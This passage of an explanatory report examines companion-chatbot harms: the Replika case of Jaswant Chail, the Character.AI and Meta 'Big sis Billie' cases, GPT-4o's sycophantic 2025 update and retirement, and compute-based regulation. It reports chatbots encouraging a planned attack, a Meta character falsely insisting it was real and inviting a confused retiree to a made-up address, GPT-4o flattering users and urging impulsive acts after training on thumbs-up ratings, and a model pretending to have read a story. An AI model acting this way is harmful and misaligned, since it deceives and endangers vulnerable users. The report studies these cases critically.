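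Three psychiatrists gave evidence. Dr Brown, who was treating Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought a lonely, depressed and suicidal person would be particularly vulnerable to the encouragement Sarai seemed to have given. Professor Blackwood, the prosecution's expert, did not think Chail had been psychotic but also thought the chatbot's supportive replies might have strengthened his intentions. Dr Hafferty, who had treated Chail earlier, believed Chail had lost contact with reality and formed an emotional and sexual relationship with the chatbot.

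Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by Christmas, and perhaps since September, but was not psychotic when he first thought of killing the Queen. By December he believed that Sarai was an angel he could reach through the app. He had seen and heard imaginary figures since he was abused as a child, and Hilliard thought it reasonably possible that these were now appearing in a new form. So the chatbot became part of a delusion that may have begun before he used it.

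Sarai's effect on Chail's behaviour is harder to judge. It may have encouraged the attack and influenced its timing. Chail booked his ticket on the day Sarai reassured him about acting early, but he had been searching for the royal family's Christmas arrangements since September. Sarai may also have helped to stop the attack. Chail told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered its reply that his purpose was to live. Hilliard accepted this account, although Chail gave it two months after his arrest.

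The judge sentenced him to nine years' custody, beginning in hospital. The judge reduced the sentence for mental disorder but made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement. Replika's developer was not a party to the case. It announced its safer fine-tuning in the same year.

### Sewell Setzer III and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders, Google and its parent company, Alphabet, alleging that the app had caused his death. No court has decided whether it did.

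According to the complaint, Setzer began using Character.AI shortly after his fourteenth birthday in April 2023, and his mental health declined severely soon afterwards. One of the characters he talked to was from *Game of Thrones*. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports the allegation that the company designed the app to manipulate users, with characters that presented themselves as real people and even lovers. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) criticised the chatbots' memory, which she said captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

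The defendants argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all her claims, and that the app was not legally a product. Google added that it had only invested in Character.AI and provided services to it. Character.AI would not discuss the suit, but a spokesperson pointed to prominent notices in the app telling users that its characters aren't real people.

Judge Anne Conway ruled on these arguments in May 2025. At this stage a court asks whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts were true, so it doesn't weigh the evidence. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, summarises the order:

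- Most of the claims could proceed, including wrongful death and product liability.
- The court was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the characters' output was speech, though the company could defend its users' right to receive speech.
- The app counted as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools, but not where they concerned ideas or expressions within it.

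She dismissed the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that she found their alleged conduct not outrageous enough. She also dismissed the claims against Alphabet.

The ruling separates an app's design from what its characters express, which differs somewhat from the distinction between persona and capability. Age checks are unrelated to how well a model reasons, but the complaint also objects to how realistic the characters were, and a more capable model can make a character more realistic. Neither the ruling nor the coverage of it depended on which model the app used, and that model's capability is hard to establish from outside. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, recalls that the founders,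 two former Google employees, spoke of "personalized superintelligence", but this was a sales pitch and isn't evidence of how capable the model was.

The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and the plaintiffs permanently ended the case on 15 October. The terms are not on the public docket. Moen found no case in which a court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

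While the lawsuits were under way, Character.AI added messages that point users to mental health resources, and in October 2025 it announced that users under 18 could no longer have open-ended conversations with its characters. These users could still make one-off stories and videos in the app, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Neither change limited the characters' capabilities.

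Kentucky's attorney general has also sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots encouraged self-harm and disordered eating in conversations from 2025. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not get the app to repeat this behaviour after the company had added more safeguards. A reporter's brief test can't show how often the behaviour occurred before or still occurs.

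On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy protection and began looking for a buyer. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that it would close the platform if it found no acceptable offer.

### Meta's "Big sis Billie"

Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey, was 76 when he began exchanging messages with a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. He had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration to cook professionally. By early 2025 he was often confused and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

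The character, "Big sis Billie", was based on one that Meta launched in 2023 with the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner. It introduced itself as "your older sister and confidante". *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes a conversation of only about a thousand words. Wongbandue's first message was "T", apparently a typing error. His daughter said that all of the chatbot's replies after that were flirtatious.

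He told the character that he liked it and that he had had a stroke and was confused, but he never asked for romantic role-play. The character declared feelings "beyond just sisterly love" and proposed meeting in person. He suggested they wait and see. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him an address in New York and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

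On 25 March he packed a suitcase. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip, and his wife hid his phone. His son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him from leaving. That evening he hurried towards the station in the dark, fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

Writing the messages required very little capability. The address he received, "123 Main Street", is a standard American placeholder. To go on the trip, he had to overlook this and believe that a stranger had fallen in love with him within a few messages. His illness probably made both easier. A more capable model might have reacted to what he had told it about his stroke, but it might also have invented a more convincing address. Reuters did not identify the model.

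Meta had labelled the character as AI, but weakly. The chat opened with a warning that AI generated the messages, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen. "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name, while a blue check mark, which Meta uses to mark authentic profiles, appeared beside its picture. Chail had received a much clearer answer when he asked Sarai the same kind of question, but he still believed in the relationship.

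Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved its internal rules, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which ran to more than 200 pages. A second Reuters report, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, adds that the rules described acceptable but not necessarily ideal behaviour. The rules allowed romantic conversations with children and did not require information to be accurate. They also did not restrict characters from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users.

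Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them said that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

Meta declined to discuss Wongbandue's death, but said the character was not Kendall Jenner and did not claim to be her. It confirmed the rules were genuine, said the examples involving children were erroneous, and removed them. It kept the rules that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults. Four months after the death, the character still flirted with a Reuters reporter and suggested a date at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

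### Why incidents cannot measure influence

None of these cases has a comparison group, so nobody knows what Chail would have done in December 2021 without Replika, or what would have happened to Setzer without Character.AI.

Large user numbers, already a problem in judging the Belgian case, make it even harder to draw conclusions from a few deaths. In a letter to Meta, US senator Edward Markey cited a survey by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. Suppose that a country has 20 million teenagers and that 6 in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. These two figures are round numbers chosen for the example. If 72% of the teenagers have used a companion, there are 14.4 million users. If these users have the same risk as other teenagers and companions have no effect on it, the expected number of deaths among them is

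14,400,000 × 6 ÷ 100,000 = 864 a year.

The next table shows how this number would change if companions affected the risk.

| Effect of companions on users' risk | Expected deaths among users each year |
|---|---|
| Lower it by 10% | 778 |
| None | 864 |
| Raise it by 10% | 950 |

In all three cases, hundreds of families a year could find chatbot conversations on the phone of a child who had died. A few widely reported deaths would be consistent with any of them, including the one where companions save 86 lives a year. The survey counted teenagers who had tried a companion only once, but the same problem applies to regular users. If one user in twenty were a heavy user with the same risk as the others, about 43 heavy users would die each year even if the app had no effect.

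The example also shows that even when companions cause some deaths, it can be hard to tell whether one caused a particular death. In the last row, companions cause 86 of the 950 deaths, or about 9%. Someone who knew only that a teenager had died and had used a companion would have to estimate a 9% chance that the companion made the difference. Saved conversations matter because they can provide details that raise or lower that figure a great deal.

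Wongbandue's case is the least open to this objection. His fall was an accident that might have happened on some other errand. But very few men of 76 hurry to an address invented by a chatbot, and his journey was a clear change in behaviour that followed directly from the character's invitation. His daughter thought he would probably not have believed in the woman in New York if the character hadn't claimed to be real.

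Chail's case is much weaker evidence of influence because he was already ill, and had formed the plan and bought the weapon, before he started talking to Sarai. But illness can also make someone easier to influence, as Dr Brown suggested.

Selective reporting distorts the picture further. Reporters cover deaths and crimes linked to chatbots, but they seldom hear about a user who was close to suicide and felt better after a conversation. Lawyers choose cases with striking messages, and families or prosecutors decide which messages become public. Details can also change as a story spreads. Gizmodo attributed to prosecutors the claim that Chail had not decided to act until he shared his thoughts with Sarai, but according to Hilliard's dates, he had owned the crossbow for more than three weeks before he joined Replika.

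### What a single case can establish

Incidents can reveal harms that trials are too small to detect. The month-long trial of steered chatbots had 2,028 participants. If a persona caused a catastrophe for one user in 100,000, the expected number in that trial would be 0.02, and its averages would look reassuring, but there would be about 100 among ten million users. Case reports are also often the first sign of rare side effects from medicines, although other methods are needed to estimate how common they are.

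Companies are better placed to find out. Chai randomly assigns users to different versions of its system, and it now has a classifier for signs of suicidal thoughts. A company with both could compare how often the classifier flags users of a warm persona and users of a flatter one. Suppose each version had 100,000 users and the classifier flagged one in a thousand users of the flatter persona each month. A 30% increase with the warm persona would mean about 130 flagged users instead of 100, which is just large enough to distinguish from chance. The company would need to check that the warm persona wasn't simply leading people to write more openly about distress they already felt.

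Sarai ran on a model from before ChatGPT, and its replies were crude and contradictory. A man who was preparing to kill the Queen still confided in it, loved it and expected to join it after death. This one well-documented case is enough to show that a character can play a part in a serious crime without advanced reasoning. It does not show that the character caused the crime, but it is evidence against any rule that treats less capable models as safe by default.

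It doesn't follow that more capable models are safer, or that capability makes no difference. Recent lawsuits also involve general assistants, which are far more capable than anything Replika could have used in 2021. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a November 2026 case in which a North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini, on their 13-year-old daughter's school-issued laptop, drew her into a "life-threatening obsession". In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT. These are all allegations, and the number of lawsuits against a company depends partly on how many people use its product.

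## GPT-4o: the warm model that users fought to keep

GPT-4o was among the most capable models when OpenAI released it in May 2024, unlike the small models behind Chai and the early Replika. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it remained ChatGPT's default for 451 days, the longest of any model excluding the original ChatGPT model. By August 2025 it had lost its technical lead, yet thousands of users campaigned to get it back when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, a stronger but less warm model.

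### The April 2025 update

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's personality several times through new post-training. An update it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025 made the model far more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

When OpenAI trains a model with reinforcement learning, it scores each reply by combining several reward signals, such as whether the reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

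An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan.

| Reply | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 10% | Total if thumbs count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Calls the plan brilliant | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

Training favours the reply with the higher total score, so the model would learn to flatter if thumbs ratings counted for more than a third. OpenAI has not published the weights it used for the ratings.

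OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a reply feels at the time, and in the month-long steering trial, a friendlier model appealed to users most in the first conversation.

The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small live trial seemed to like it. But such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to earn good ratings was likely to do well. None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

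By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The most sycophantic GPT-4o was in full use for only about three days. The campaign to save GPT-4o came months after OpenAI had gone back to a more balanced version, which many people still found very warm.

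The update is unusually clear evidence that a developer can change a leading model's manner without building a larger model. The difference in persuasiveness between two earlier versions of GPT-4o had already suggested this. The update is weaker evidence about influence, because OpenAI didn't publish any measurements of how it affected users.

### Replacement, protest and retirement

On 7 August 2025 GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model, and most users lost access to GPT-4o without notice. Within days OpenAI brought it back, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). In its later retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT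 for good on 13 February 2026, though business customers could use it inside their own custom chatbots until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page.

Two studies examined protesters' posts under the hashtag #keep4o on X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Some posts did both, but most did neither. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another told OpenAI, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

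Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and classified them with a smaller relative of GPT-4o. Of these posts, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style of conversation or quality of replies | 31% |
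| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public value or ethics | 25% |
| Personal support or shared history | 11% |

These posts came from only 6,270 accounts, and people who join a campaign to save a model are not typical users. When OpenAI announced the retirement in January 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is a little misleading, since most people without a subscription couldn't choose it. If, say, one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Even so, most people had evidently switched to other models, and only a minority had a strong bond with GPT-4o.

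Some users complained about GPT-5's competence. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which examines reactions on Reddit, reports that one user had found GPT-4o sharp at criticising fiction but said GPT-5 invented details and pretended to have read a story. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes an English-speaking user who thought the new model struggled with reasoning. GPT-5 was the stronger model overall, but it didn't seem so to these users, so they didn't experience the switch as trading warmth for intelligence.

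### Was it the warmth?

The switch is a poor natural experiment, meaning one in which an outside event, not a researcher, determines who is affected, because so much changed on the same day. People had spent months learning how GPT-4o responded, and some had built their working routines around it. They also lost a choice they thought they had paid for. OpenAI drew attention to the loss by having GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch. After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, users had to pay to keep it, so those who protested the second time were probably a more devoted group.

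The equation from the first section has no term for familiarity. If F stands for how used people are to a model, the change in its hold on them is roughly

change = b × (rise in C) − d × (fall in P) − f × (fall in F),

leaving out the interaction between capability and persona. The protests suggest that this total was negative for the protesters. They don't reveal how much of the fall came from d and how much from f. They do show that a rise in capability was not enough to transfer the bond.

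Anger about losing a choice was partly separate from grief. In Lai's data, 52% of posts that described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced", included demands for rights or consent, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Expressions of grief and friendship were about equally common in both groups. But only 31 posts used the coercive terms, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

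The second wave of protest is more revealing because by February 2026 OpenAI had given its newer models warmer personalities and let users choose a friendly style, yet posting under #keep4o peaked around the final retirement. The new warmth may have been a poor copy, since Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were still objecting to the newer model's colder personality. Or users may have wanted the particular character they knew, in which case a friendlier new one would not have satisfied them. The protesters had also had six months to organise by then.

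Shared history seems to have mattered relatively little. It was the least common of the six reasons in Wu's table, though posts that mentioned it usually also mentioned trust or a relationship. This fits the steering trial, where memory had little effect on attachment.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) dispute that the newer models were less empathetic. They ran the same 14 scripted conversations five times on each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. The scripts include users who are grieving, lonely or suicidal, or who try to start a romance with the AI. An automated judge scored every reply from 1 to 10. The average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, a difference that could easily be chance.

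The protesters may still have noticed a real change. The researchers instructed all three models to be warm, which may have hidden a difference in how they normally respond. They also used the smallest GPT-5 model rather than the one that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. And a reply can score highly for acknowledging someone's feelings but lack the jokes and enthusiasm that a particular user loved.

### How many users showed signs of distress

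OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often users showed signs of serious mental health problems or excessive attachment. It gives each estimate as a share of weekly active users and as a share of all messages.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
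| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the first column counts only explicit signs, while the second also includes implicit ones and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The attachment category covers only people who seem exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations.

Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added. The share with signs of psychosis or mania is seven basis points, close to the "few basis points" that Altman mentioned to Cowen.

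These figures don't measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because many of these people may have been ill before they used it. OpenAI warns that the estimates are also sensitive to small detection errors. If 5 in 10,000 users showed signs of psychosis, a detector might find 4 of them but also wrongly flag 1 in 2,000 of the other users. It would then flag about 9 people, about 5 of them by mistake.

OpenAI also compared its models on difficult conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5, released on 3 October. A separate automated test compared the update with the August version of GPT-5 on over 1,000 conversations of each type.

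| Type of conversation | Reduction in undesired replies, updated GPT-5 against GPT-4o | Acceptable replies, August GPT-5 | Acceptable replies, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 39% | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% | 97% |

The rise from 27% to 92% probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly, so the older model was bound to score low. A new model that failed just as often, but in different conversations, would also have scored higher. OpenAI also wrote the definition of an acceptable reply and trained the model to meet it. The comparison by clinicians is more convincing, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI estimates that in actual use the update reduced replies falling short of its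 standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject.

### Lawsuits over suicide and delusions

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after long use of ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, defective design and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). On the same day, OpenAI listed its safeguards in long conversations among the things it needed to improve, in *Helping people when they need it most*.

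OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also cited messages in which he said he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it. If the count is right, the model often detected that he was in danger. A court would still have to consider what else it wrote to him, and whether it should have ended the conversation or alerted someone.

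In February 2026 San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped the Raine case with eleven others. The lawyers who requested the grouping blamed features such as a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy and constant availability. They also alleged that ChatGPT often failed to detect acute distress or delusions, which is closer to a complaint about capability. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* says the lawsuits arose from GPT-4o. In August the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

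States have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were not. The states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. In its account of the April update, OpenAI explains the same behaviour differently, saying that it rewarded replies that users liked and failed to check why they liked them.

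Other cases involve delusions. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoia. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let that suit continue alongside a state case over his mother's death. The judge found the two cases different enough to run at the same time but did not rule on what caused either death.

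In one lawsuit, the plaintiff attributes the harm partly to the model's skill. She alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients. According to her complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), he could not otherwise have produced such long and authoritative-looking documents so quickly. A sycophantic model as weak as GPT-J might have agreed with all his beliefs, but it would have been much less useful for writing the reports.

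### Can a more capable model protect users?

People in danger don't always say so. A user might mention a lost job early in a conversation, give away a pet an hour later and then ask an innocent-sounding question about medicines. A model has to connect these messages to respond safely, and a small model that loses track of a children's story probably can't. If larger models are better at this, a capability cap could slightly reduce a companion's influence while removing a protection for users.

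Keeman and Keeman provide some support for this argument. The average score for detecting a crisis rose from 8.41 with GPT-4o to 8.93 with o4-mini and 9.20 with GPT-5-mini. The gap was much wider in one scripted conversation with a child who was self-harming. GPT-4o scored 3.6 as the child first revealed the problem, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

However, GPT-5-mini scored lower than GPT-4o on avoiding harmful or unqualified advice (9.28 versus 9.70), and the gap was wider in a conversation about panic attacks (7.64 versus 9.68). None of the scenarios involved a user with delusions, so the study can't show whether the newer models would have handled someone like Soelberg better.

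OpenAI has reported further gains since the improvement in crisis detection. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did significantly better than earlier models on test conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI also reports that its newer voice model, GPT-Live-1, gave acceptable replies to 84% of artificial test prompts about mental health, compared with 57% for its predecessor. Independent evidence on flattery is less encouraging. *FIGS* found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, were often sycophantic under ordinary instructions.

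All these comparisons have the same weakness as the switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Newer models are more capable, but their developers have also trained them specifically to respond to distress. GPT-5-mini was the smallest model of its generation, so its better crisis detection may come more from training than from size.

The October update to GPT-5 comes closer to separating the two, because OpenAI changed the behaviour of an existing model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions. Accuracy fell slightly, from 46% to 44%, although the same update greatly improved the replies in the mental health test, even allowing for the way OpenAI chose the test conversations. SimpleQA doesn't measure reasoning, however, so the update could have improved reasoning without raising the score.

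A month later OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the new model did slightly worse than the October version on tests of mental health and emotional reliance, though still better than the August one. Early measurements from live use also suggested worse results on emotional reliance, but a small improvement on mental health, with wide margins of error for both. A more capable model evidently isn't always safer, and a developer may lose some gains in safety when making a model more appealing.

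A further reason for doubt is that GPT-4o, a leading model when OpenAI released it, missed signs of danger that a later small model caught. A model may need to be capable to recognise subtle distress, but it also has to learn how to respond. Researchers could test this by giving a small and a large model the same safety training and comparing their replies to the same long conversations.

A capable model can also protect users without being the one they are attached to. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to a different model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Some users complained about this in #keep4o posts, because the character they were confiding in could change when they most wanted it. The comparison by OpenAI's clinicians suggests that the replacement would usually have given a safer reply. A cap at a tenth of Grok-3-beta's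 compute would have allowed GPT-4o but might have ruled out a stronger model to take over these conversations.

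## Capability limits and companion-chatbot laws

Laws that mention training compute use it to decide which developers must do extra safety work, not to cap it. The most prominent proposals for a cap date from November 2026 and concern dangers other than charismatic personas. Legislators in several places have begun to regulate companion chatbots by what they do, whatever the size of the model, and these rules cover very different products from the compute-based ones.

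### Which models cross the compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with a model above that threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue.

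The rule of thumb from the first section gives a rough idea of which models these laws cover. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The table repeats the calculation for other models. The last two figures are outside estimates.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
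|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 0.4 trillion | 1.4 × 10²² | No | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 15.6 trillion | 7.5 × 10²³ | No | No |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

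GPT-J, the model Chai was using when the Belgian man died, would have needed about 700 times as much training compute to reach the European threshold. Users in the month-long trial became attached to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that is also below both the European and Californian thresholds, though training it on 24 trillion tokens would have put it above the European one. GPT-4o, which people campaigned to keep, is above the European threshold but below the one in California's SB 53, so that law would not have covered it.

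Under European law, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and one criterion it may consider is how many people use the model. A small model behind a very popular companion chatbot could in principle qualify.

Changing a persona takes almost no compute. Ibrahim and colleagues made their models warmer with 3,667 rewritten replies and two passes through the data. If each reply and the conversation before it came to 1,000 tokens, warming the 70-billion-parameter Llama took about

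6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (3,667 × 1,000 × 2) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

or one two-millionth of its original training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Written instructions need no training at all.

Compute has also become a worse guide to capability. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he warned a 10²⁶ threshold alone could miss fairly capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects that this would affect Anthropic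 more than most of its competitors.

The disclosed figures include reinforcement learning, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). backslashN worries that this is bad for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶. Either way, the compute needed for a given level of persuasiveness has probably fallen since Hackenburg and colleagues measured it, and a fixed cap would restrict less each year.

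### Persuasion in the labs' own rules

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes most of the harms associated with charismatic AI personas. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon. Suicides that followed separate chatbot conversations would probably not count as a single incident, even if there were more than 50.

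The labs' own safety frameworks could be more flexible. In them, developers specify in advance which capabilities would create intolerable risks without adequate safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make weapons of mass destruction.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion. Its highest risk level was for models that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in 2024, it rated the model low on every tracked risk except persuasion, where the model's written text narrowly reached medium. The framework allowed OpenAI to release models rated medium.

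In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Ten days later it finished rolling out the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The old persuasion category would probably not have stopped that update, because OpenAI had tested for persuasion with political messages and not with flattery.

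In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with expected harm on a severe scale. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also lists harmful manipulation among four systemic risks that signatories must assess, but only for models in the systemic-risk category.

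Thresholds of this kind could capture a charismatic persona's influence, since a lab can test the finished model on people and measure whether their opinions change. But the lab tests the model with its own instructions, before an app developer gives it a persona such as a jealous girlfriend. A threshold for severe manipulation also wouldn't cover a companion that makes its users slightly lonelier.

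### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared ceiling on development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI progress comes from training models to predict text better, and that labs should therefore compare their models by perplexity. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of pᵢ at each of N positions, then

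log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ,

and perplexity is e raised to that number. Lower is better. Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The log-perplexity is 0.77 and the perplexity 2.15, so the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely words. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pre-training loss.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

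Eight days later Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded the idea into a proposal about how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes its two principles: limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer must show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

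Perplexity would also be hard to compare across labs. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models each give a sentence a total probability of one in a thousand, but one splits it into five tokens and the other into ten, their log-perplexities are 1.38 and 0.69, although they predict the sentence equally well.

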